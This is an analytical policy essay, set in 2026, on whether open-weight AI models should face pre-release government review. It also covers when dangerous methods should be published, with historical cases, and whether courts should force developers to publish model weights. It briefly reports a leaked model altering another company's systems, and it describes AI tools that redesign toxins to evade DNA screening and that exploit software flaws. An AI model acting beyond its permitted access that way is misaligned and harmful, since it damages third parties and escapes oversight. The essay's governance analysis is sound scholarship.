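In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports that the order called on major developers to submit new models to the government 30 days before release, and gave officials 60 days to finalise the process. The deadline passed on 1 August without an announcement. Three days later, White House officials told leading American AI companies in a private meeting that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to sources in The Straits Times' *China’s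 open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

There are reasons to exempt open models from review. A review could delay American developers while Chinese ones continued to publish, and a Chinese company might refuse to take part. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned that a formal regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. NTIA considered the best closed models a good indicator of what open models would soon be able to do, so reviewing only closed models could give early warning about open ones, though officials would still need some way to act on it.

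Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued against the exemption on 13 August in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. A contractor's error let version 1.1, a closed model, onto the internet during a test, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, that open version would avoid the government's tests, while a similar closed model would be eligible for them.

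Some critics consider such tests pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, but a closed model's host can at least respond. A better reason to test an open model is to learn what it can do without its safeguards while its developer can still decide not to publish it.

MacCarthy supports banning dangerous models that fail their assessments, and argues that the government could enforce a ban through platforms and cloud companies, although neither could control private copies. For developers abroad, he suggests making compliance a condition of access to the US market and seeking China's cooperation. A company that wants American customers might comply, but the condition would have little influence over one that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

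The exemption is difficult to justify on grounds of option value. The government can test a hosted model after release and ask the company to withdraw it, but it must test an open model before release to be able to prevent publication. The delay need not reduce the benefit much, either. If each period in the worked example lasts four months, a 30-day review loses about 2.5 units of benefit. Even if the test catches only 60% of dangerous models, waiting is then worth about 11 units, compared with 5 for publishing immediately. If there is an 80% chance that an equivalent model will appear in the second period anyway, a perfect 30-day test and immediate publication are worth almost exactly the same. A short review is therefore easiest to justify for a model that is clearly ahead of every other open model.

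## Publishing dangerous methods and algorithms

Officials can test a model before its release because one company holds the weights. A method, such as a way to train a model or alter a virus, is harder to hold back. A researcher may be able to explain it in a conference talk, and another team may work it out independently.

### Weights and methods compared

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It also published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from its general model V3 and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Nobody had to write out examples of good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, explains that simple rules defined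 success, such as whether the answer was correct, the code ran and the text had the required format.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages. It first trained the model on thousands of readable, conversational examples, and then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In the third stage, it had the model write many answers, kept the best, added material on other subjects, and trained the model to imitate the resulting set of about 800,000 samples. A final round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

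An expert could remember this outline after one reading, whereas R1's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes. But to build a working model from the outline, a team needs a strong base model, a lot of computing power, and people who can fill in the missing details. Someone who downloads the weights needs only the means to run them.

A method can also outlast the model it came from. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (June 2025) cites an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning and several ways to make models reason more briefly. Some of this work responded to o1, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, so not all of it derives from DeepSeek's paper, but all of it would remain if every copy of R1 were deleted. Developers can also apply DeepSeek's method to each new base model, and a better base model will usually give a better result.

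The marginal risk of a method is hard to test because the method may later be applied to models that do not exist yet. By contrast, OpenAI was able to train gpt-oss for harmful tasks before release and measure what it could do.

However, others can rediscover a method, so keeping it secret may only delay its spread. The delay depends on how many teams are looking for it and how close they are to finding it. R1's method improves reasoning in general, so its case is evidence of how methods spread but not of how much harm they do.

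### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research causes more misuse than it prevents. They argue that this depends largely on what people already know, whether they can use the new knowledge, whether a fix exists, and how long it takes to deploy.

Publication gives attackers little if they already have the knowledge, would soon find it themselves, or lack the skill or equipment to use it. It most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone," who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. Defenders likewise gain little from a warning about a danger they already understand.

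Each part of a publication helps different people. An insight mainly helps skilled teams that could not quite have found it themselves. Code mainly helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper, and weights help those who cannot afford the training. A team that publishes its insight but withholds the code and weights therefore hinders weaker attackers much more than strong ones.

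Researchers often justify publishing a dangerous method by saying that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids a problem with judging releases separately, which is that each one can make the next easier to justify. But if only one team follows the rule, it may give up the benefits of publishing and still see the result appear elsewhere a month later.

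Fixes vary greatly between fields, as the paper's examples show.

| Published knowledge | Possible fix | Deploying the fix |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates reach many users |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the master-key system | Someone must change the locks in each building |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine, but some viruses resist all attempts to make one | Slow even when a vaccine exists |
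| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against a nuclear bomb | Shelters help a little, and their builders don't need to know how to enrich uranium |
| How to imitate a voice | Stop trusting voices, or detect fakes | People must change their habits, or companies must monitor calls |

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits rather than software flaws. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice, for example, to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. A detector might catch such a call, but it would have to monitor innocent calls too, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The researchers who built Grover, a 2019 model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could be trained on many of them.

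They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They do not count other benefits, such as scientific progress, so a paper that increases misuse could still be worth publishing.

The conclusion fits the fake text and voices that worried people in 2020 better than today's hacking models. When a model finds a software flaw, somebody can often patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning implies that a method for finding flaws should be safer to publish than one for imitating voices, provided defenders have time to use it.

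### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Computer security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker, wait for a patch, and then publish. The delay is often about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe think there is a reasonable case for publishing after the maker has had time to respond, because attackers may well find the flaw without help and a patch can remove it completely.

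The practice is now normal in the field, which suggests that researchers and software companies find it workable. The number of attacks it has prevented is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which flaws criminals would have found if researchers had stayed silent.

AI makes disclosure harder to time, because a patch also reveals where the flaw was. GLM-5.3, for example, had access to the patches when it attacked flaws in Chrome. People may therefore have less time than before to install an update safely. Models also find flaws faster than people can repair them, as Z.ai's register showed before GLM-5.3's release. A one-month delay may be long enough for a large company with one flaw to fix, but not for a volunteer who receives fifty reports at once.

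### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had an economics degree and no security clearance. He had spent six months piecing the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He and his editors believed that secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about nuclear weapons.

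In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts of its article. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes advanced industry and a team of scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an important step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

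Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make and called the difference between them a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, he would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed publication, the result could be nuclear war, which would be irreversible. This is essentially an argument from option value, and a strong one if an injunction can keep the information secret.

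There were already signs that it could not. According to a statement in the magazine's archive, *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript. The editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a recording from Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written his own article on the subject after a week in public libraries, without contacting *The Progressive*. Knoll said the court order barred him from saying whether that article was accurate.

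In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out a less accurate design from public sources. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The injunction had delayed the article by several months. No one can say whether the article later helped any country build a bomb, since a government that had used it would have little reason to admit doing so.

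### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* explains that ferrets are the animals researchers use most to study human flu. Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

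The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December all 23 members voted to recommend removing key details and giving them only to researchers who needed them. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The journals agreed, although no law required them to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government write a plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists.

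In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days. They later extended the pause and ended it a year after announcing it, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes. After a February 2012 meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers.

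In March the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not soon enable an attack. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu.

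The minority thought Fouchier's altered viruses seemed to have both properties, so his paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help health officials, because surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. The two groups disagreed about how much the paper would help an attacker and whether defenders could use it.

The board also had a practical problem. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The board's report called for such a system. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter quoted by CTV News that the agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration". The change of mind is therefore only partly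 evidence that the papers were safer than they had seemed, because the board also had to choose between releasing everything and withholding details from public health researchers who could have used them.

The US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No known attack has used either paper, but biological attacks are so rare that this would probably be true even if the minority had been right.

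### AI-redesigned toxins

Thirteen years later, a research team set up the kind of controlled sharing that the board had lacked. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that make DNA to order, which use software to check whether a customer is ordering the genes for something dangerous.

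Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, explains that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as ricin, so that screening software failed to recognise them. The team found this gap in a computer study, which cannot establish that the redesigned proteins would still be toxic.

The team treated the problem like a software flaw. It worked confidentially with partners for ten months, and DNA companies received patches that made their screening better at detecting redesigned proteins. The team waited until companies had widely adopted the patches, then published in *Science* in October 2025. This was feasible because a limited number of companies had to install the fix. But a patch cannot help if a company does not screen its orders.

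The team still had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted more restraint. The team sorted its data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software, and restricted access to the hazardous material.

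The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, manages access. Researchers can apply by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the programme. Microsoft says that, to its knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system before.

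IBBIS can refuse new applicants but cannot retrieve a file it has already sent, as with vetted access to a model's weights. The system's value also depends on how easily an attacker could do the same work without the files. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025. Of 13 tools that the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated high-risk, eight are open source. A skilled attacker could probably build something similar from public tools, so the restrictions matter most for people who could run the finished software but not write it.

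### Whether leaving out the details works

When a team leaves out details, other scientists may have to trust the result because they can't repeat the experiment. IBBIS largely solves this by giving the details to approved researchers, but a scientist who fails the vetting or refuses to sign the agreement still cannot check the work. In 1979, Morland and his editors similarly refused security clearances because the conditions would have limited what they could publish, so they could not attend the secret hearing in their own case.

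Other people may also be able to supply what a team omits. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University replicated and published a version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest one. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Their work is good evidence that skilled people could replace the missing weights, but weaker evidence that a typical spammer would have made the effort.

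Secrets can also leak by accident. While the *Progressive* case was under way, a researcher found that the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, held two government reports with detailed information on hydrogen bombs. The government said it had declassified them by mistake. Holtcamp warns that once a scientific manuscript exists, controlling its spread is almost impossible. The bird flu board began its review after Fouchier had announced his result and both teams had written their papers. The toxin team had a better chance of keeping its details secret because it restricted them early on.

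Even if nothing leaks, imitators learn from the announcement that the work can succeed. NSABB noted that before the ferret experiments, it was uncertain whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. A redacted paper would still have removed that uncertainty for everyone. In the *Progressive* case, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources.

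DeepSeek's R1 may be another example. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 without publishing its full training method, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model. DeepSeek may already have been close when o1 came out, but a rival's success makes an expensive attempt easier to justify. This kind of announcement helps a well-funded team much more than a lone attacker, who would still lack the method and the means to use it.

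But the announcement can also be the part the public most needs. In December 2011, NSABB wanted governments to know that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but it wanted the instructions removed. If a fix is possible, a team can stay silent until it is in place and then announce the problem, as the toxin team did. If no fix is expected, silence leaves people unaware of a danger that others may discover.

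Researchers can also restrict the data an attacker would need to train a dangerous model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes tighter controls on a narrow set of new biological data that could help AI models design more dangerous pathogens, with everything else remaining open by default. It cites ESM3, a protein model that did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. These controls could slow an attacker who already knows how to train a model. They would not affect data that is already public, and an attacker with a good laboratory might produce the missing data.

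### Decisions and proposals in 2026

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), an October paper on how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, is a recent case of partial publication. It reports its measurements but withholds templates for generating the content and other tools that would make manipulation easier. It argues that manipulators could already buy such services, while defenders needed the measurements to judge how serious the problem was. It leaves open the possibility of releasing more after a review, but only material that would not give readers a working tool.

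This reasoning fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account well, because the attackers already had much of the knowledge and the defenders lacked the evidence. But the researchers who made the argument were judging their own work, and researchers advance their careers by publishing.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposes giving decisions about restricting publication to a committee whose members sign their names. For each restriction, the committee would have to record who could misuse the work and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether a milder measure such as redaction would be enough, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld and the date of the next review. At an AI company, the internal safety team could supply the expertise where the knowledge is proprietary, but more important claims would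 still need a named outside reviewer.

A committee of this kind might struggle if AI systems start producing dangerous findings faster than people can read them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that this could make the spread of dangerous knowledge irreversible. It suggests that trusted institutions use AI scientists for sensitive research only through monitored cloud services, with identity checks and detailed records. The host could then close an account or stop a project, but could not take back what a user has already learned.

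Companies may also withhold dangerous methods without telling anyone, so outsiders mostly see the decisions of researchers who wanted to publish something. A public log would reveal some of the hidden decisions. A court asked to order a company to disclose an algorithm could also use the log to check whether the company had recorded a safety reason for secrecy before the dispute began.

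## Forced publication as a legal remedy

The developers and scientists discussed so far mostly decided for themselves whether to publish. Some people have sought or proposed orders that would force a company to publish because it trained models on unlawful data, broke promises to be open or gained too much power. None of the disputes described here ended in an order to publish a model's weights.

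Courts have forced companies to share patents, technical interfaces and data. American judges seldom apply the four-step proportionality test by name, but antitrust law requires them to tailor a remedy to the wrong, which raises many of the same questions.

### Unlawful training data

In *Fining Big Tech isn't working. Make them give away illegally trained LLMs*, an opinion article for The Register, the privacy technologist Alexander Hanff (2024) argues that if a company broke the law to train a language model, the model should enter the public domain. The company would then lose the commercial advantage it gained. Hanff prefers this to deleting the model, which would waste the resources used to train it.

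His complaint about fines has support among regulators. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) quotes Rohit Chopra, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who wrote that companies treat repeated violations as a cost of doing business. Stopping a company from profiting by breaking the law is a legitimate aim.

Publication is a poor way to help the people whose data the company used. Suppose the company trained a model on private medical messages. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and some techniques can test whether a particular record was in that data. After publication, anyone could keep trying to extract the messages with no host to stop them, so the remedy could spread the information that the company should never have used.

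Authors whose books a company copied to train its model would gain little from forced publication. They would receive no payment, and everyone would get a free tool that might compete with their work. Publication would also hurt developers that had paid for their training data, because they would have to compete with a free model built by a company that had not paid for its data.

Remedies milder than forced publication include licence fees, which a court can award to authors, and model deletion, which the FTC has ordered since its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that misused Facebook data. The FTC's orders cover any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, since a company could have to destroy a huge model over a tiny part of its training data, even if that part added nothing to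 the model's value. He accepts that deletion was plausibly reasonable in the FTC's cases so far, but no court had ruled on it when he wrote.

He wants judges to consider how culpable the company was, whom deletion would harm, and whether a narrower order would work. He also points out that disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up their gains, must match the gain and requires a causal link to the wrong. These objections apply even more strongly to forced publication. If unlawful data accounts for 1% of a model's value, publication also gives away the other 99%. Deletion harms the company and its customers, while publication can also endanger people who have never used the model.

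Wilf-Townsend warns that the threat of deletion could turn a small claim into a case on which a company's survival depends. Forced publication would give plaintiffs similar leverage, and a developer might settle a weak claim for a large sum rather than risk having to publish its weights.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in its first years. On 29 February 2024 he sued it in a California state court, alleging that it had broken its promise and demanding that it return to open source. Nobel and colleagues report that the following week he offered to drop the suit if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI". Later in March his company xAI published the weights of its Grok-1 model.

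By the time the dispute reached trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026, Musk was asking for different remedies. Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* reports that he wanted damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, removed from the board. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control.

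In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Because they were dismissed as late, the case did not settle whether a court would enforce a promise of openness by ordering publication.

Forced publication suits a broken promise to publish better than it suits misuse of data. If a developer took money on a promise to publish a model, publishing it delivers what people paid for. A refund might satisfy a donor who wanted the money back, but it would do less for one who gave so that the public could have the model. Damages paid to a charity with the same purpose would come closer to giving that donor what they paid for.

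A judge would still have to establish what the developer had promised. An order to "return to open source" could mean publishing weights, code, training data or all three, as Nobel and colleagues' account of AI's separate components implies. If the promise was to support open research, publishing papers and smaller models might fulfil it. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 without a court order, but this would not satisfy someone it had promised its best model to.

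Forced publication of a capable model is hardest to justify at the last step of the proportionality test. Founders and donors can accept a risk only for themselves, not for the people an attacker might harm. A promise to publish made before anyone knew what the model could do is also weak evidence that the parties intended to publish it whatever the danger.

### What antitrust courts have ordered

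In 1956 the telephone company AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly without royalties. In a 2020 study, the economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the licensing led to a lasting increase in inventions that built on the patents, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T still dominated the telephone business, so permission to use its inventions did not help competitors enter that market.

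The settlement is good evidence that forced sharing can encourage innovation, but it is less useful as a precedent for publishing weights. Because patents are already public, the settlement mainly gave other companies permission to use inventions they could read about, so it carried much less risk of spreading dangerous secrets than publishing weights would.

The Microsoft case came closer to forced publication. Several US states asked the court to make Microsoft disclose the source code of its Internet Explorer browser and permanently let others use and modify it for free. The trial court refused, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2004. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Google search case, the trial judge refused because the proposal did not match Microsoft's violation, would help competitors without necessarily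 helping competition, and would take away so much of the code's value that it amounted to a forced sale. Microsoft did have to disclose some technical interfaces so that other companies' software could work with Windows.

The *Memorandum Opinion* applies similar reasoning to data and algorithms. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta had found that Google unlawfully maintained its search monopoly through exclusive contracts with phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers. The contracts brought Google far more searches than its competitors received, and it used the data from those searches to improve its results. The government wanted Google to share much of what it had built with that data.

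Mehta ordered Google to share some data, but only with approved competitors. Google must give them an identifier and address for each page in its search index (its database of web pages), and tell them which pages are duplicates, when it first saw and last visited each page, each page's spam score, and whether the page is for mobile devices. Competitors get this information once, pay Google's cost of supplying it, and still have to collect and process the pages themselves. Google must also share certain data on how people use its search engine.

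Judge Mehta refused to make Google share the signals it uses to judge a page's quality and popularity. Some of these signals start from simple data such as clicks, which engineers combine into more elaborate signals. Under the government's proposal, Google could have had to hand over every signal built on user data, including parts that owed more to engineering than to the unlawful contracts. Mehta also excluded Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of 500 billion connections between people, places and things, because Google had not built it directly from search data.

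A model's weights resemble the upper part of that pyramid because they combine training data with engineering, computing power and many decisions about training. If an AI company gained its data through unlawful contracts, the reasoning in the Google case would support sharing some of that data much more readily than publishing the finished model. It would also support sharing with selected competitors rather than the public, because restoring competition between companies does not require giving the model to hobbyists.

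Sharing may also help competition less than its supporters hope. The *Memorandum Opinion* discusses a study estimating that access to Google's data would raise the proportion of Bing's desktop users who click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. The researchers tentatively predicted a shift in market share of only about 1%. Mehta noted that the effect could be larger on phones, where Bing had far less data, and for smaller search engines.

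Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, argued that continual sharing would discourage investment, because Google could not keep the returns and competitors could rely on its work. The government's economist replied that stronger competitors would push Google to keep improving. Mehta considered both arguments and required Google to share the index data only once. Murphy's objection would apply most strongly to an order to publish every future model. Requiring a company to publish one old model would discourage investment much less, though companies might still worry about the next order.

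In a small example of forced publication, the judgment also requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its advertising auctions, so that it cannot raise prices by secretly adjusting them. Advertisers need this information and it is almost useless to someone planning an attack, so public disclosure is much easier to justify here than for a model's weights.

### Concentrated power and retired models

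A company can become very powerful without breaking the law, in which case a court has no violation to correct. Forcing the company to publish its models because of its power would normally require new legislation. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose participants disagreed over whether openness should be mandatory or conditional. It also argues that openness can serve dominant companies too, because they can profit from outside developers' contributions.

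Spreading power is a legitimate aim, but publishing weights addresses only part of what concentrates it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes heavy concentration in chips and cloud computing as well as in models. Three companies dominated cloud computing, and the paper cites estimates that Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for AI processors. Someone with a large model's weights may still have to rent computers from one of the three cloud companies.

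It suggests publicly provided alternatives and rules that require powerful companies to serve customers on equal terms or make their products work with other companies' products. A legislature can change such rules if they work badly. The rules can cover cloud computing as well as models, so they may spread power more effectively than publishing one model. They are slower to help someone who doesn't want to depend on any supplier, but that person could often use a model that is already public.

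After a developer retires a model, researchers may still need it to repeat an experiment, and businesses may have built products around it. Retiring the model is a legal wrong only if the developer broke a contract or some other duty. Even then, users need continued access for a limited period more than they need the weights to be published. A court could require the developer to keep the model running or to let another company host it.

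The case for publication is stronger if the developer has no further use for the model and nobody else will host it. An old model can still be dangerous or contain private data, though, and the developer may never have tested it for the dangers that matter today.

### When the court is wrong

An appeals court can cancel a fine and order the money returned, but it has no equivalent way to reverse the publication of weights.

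Google has made a similar complaint about the much narrower order in its case. It appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing requirement during the appeal. MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* quotes its argument that it would otherwise have to "irreversibly disclose" valuable assets and user data. Google added that people outside the case had an interest in what happened to their searches. MLex's *Google files reply supporting partial stay of US search monopoly suit ruling* (2026) reports that Google complained in February that the government had not explained how anyone could undo the effects.

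Mehta refused the request on 7 May as premature. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes him as writing that the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the identity of the competitors were "far from established". *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data.

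Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and a group of states also appealed the remedies ruling in February, after Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The appeals court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027, according to Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. Preparations for sharing the data have been delayed. Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, describes Mehta's frustration at a hearing on 30 October, almost a year after his final judgment.

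The delay is bad for competitors, but it gives the appeals court a chance to rule before much of the data is shared. A judge who ordered a developer to publish weights could not rely on such a delay, because uploading a file takes little preparation. The order would need to postpone publication until every appeal has ended. Until then, a third party could hold a copy of the weights that the developer could not destroy.

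Waiting that long would probably make the order less dangerous but also less useful. The government sued Google in October 2020, and more than six years will have passed before the appeals court hears arguments. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by a year or less, so after a similar delay the disputed model would probably add little risk, but it would also give competitors little that they could not already download. An order that also covered the developer's newest models would be more useful to competitors, but it would bring back the risk.

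A judge can also correctly find that a developer committed a violation but misjudge how dangerous its model is. The parties might present years of evidence about contracts and none about biological weapons. The people most exposed to an attack would have no lawyer in the case, and perhaps neither side would have a reason to speak for them. A plaintiff who wants the weights benefits from playing down the danger, while a developer that wants to keep them benefits from exaggerating it.

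Courts sometimes protect people who aren't parties to a case. Judge Amit Mehta refused to ban Google from paying phone makers and browser developers to place its search engine on their products, because some of those companies would have suffered crippling losses. A judge considering forced publication could apply the same principle by appointing an independent expert to test the model and inviting evidence from government security agencies. If the tests found a serious danger, the developer's misconduct would not justify exposing everyone else to it.

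### Property and speech

An American developer could also argue that an order to publish takes its property. The US Constitution's Takings Clause stops the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court decided this protection covers trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data.

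Trade secrecy matters especially for weights. Musser argues that copyright does not protect them, because they come from a mathematical process and have no human author, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. A trade secret loses its protection when the public learns it, so publication would end the developer's legal protection for the weights, even if the developer could still earn money by hosting the model.

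Few cases address how far this protection goes. Musser identifies only one in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which concerned a Massachusetts law on tobacco formulas. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid. One thought disclosure completely destroyed the property, and the other applied a test that weighs several factors, including the owner's loss and reasonable expectations.

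In December 2025 xAI used a similar argument against a California law that makes developers publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such high-level disclosures threatened any trade secret, and xAI appealed. A developer ordered to publish its weights would find it much easier to show that it was losing a secret.

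These disputes concerned rules for companies that had not necessarily done anything wrong. A court order that corrects a proven violation is easier to defend against a takings claim, because the government does not normally compensate a company for damages it has to pay. That defense weakens the more the value of the weights exceeds the harm the developer caused or its unlawful profit.

If the government did owe compensation, the amount could be enormous. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the Musk verdict, and its models are among its main assets. Paying a developer the full value of its weights would also defeat the purpose of an order meant to deprive it of unlawful gains. Musser suggests that disclosure laws should let companies seek compensation through arbitration, as the system in *Monsanto* did. He also notes that governments sometimes owe nothing when they act in an emergency,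 and that states have more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. Those exceptions could help a regulator that wants a company's safety tests, but they are an awkward justification for distributing a model that might endanger the public.

The developer might also object that the order compels it to speak. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court let a state require advertisers to include factual and uncontroversial information about their services. Google's disclosures about its advertising auctions are fairly close to that kind of notice, but an order to publish the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights is much further from it.

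This objection would fail if a court decided that weights are more like a machine than a statement, which Vagle considers an open question. The objection is stronger against an order to publish a secret training method, because the company's engineers would have to explain in words something they had chosen not to say.

### Narrower remedies

A judge who finds a violation can choose among several remedies that don't require publication. These remedies suit different wrongs, and some are easier to reverse than others.

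| Remedy | Wrong it suits best | Main weakness | How far a court can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | A measurable loss, such as an unpaid licence fee | A rich company may accept it as a cost | Almost completely, with interest |
| Model deletion | Continuing harm from a model trained on unlawful data | May destroy far more than the company gained | Almost completely if someone keeps a sealed copy; otherwise only by retraining |
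| Licence to named competitors | Monopoly | Copies may leak | It can end lawful use, but not what competitors have learned |
| Ordered hosted access | Unfair exclusion, or retirement in breach of contract | Someone must supervise price and quality | It can end future use, but not recall past answers |
| Supervised inspection | A dispute about how a model works or what it learned | Helps few people outside the case | It can end access, but inspectors remember what they saw |
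| Deposit with a third party | A risk that the developer will destroy or abandon the model | The third party needs strong security | Completely, until the third party gives out a copy |
| Forced publication | A broken promise to publish | Exposes everyone to misuse | It can stop official downloads, but not recall copies |

Payment is usually the best starting point because a judge can adjust the amount to the harm. It works less well when money cannot replace what someone lost, such as the privacy of their medical records. In those cases, deleting the model can stop it from causing further harm, although this cannot recover data that people have already extracted.

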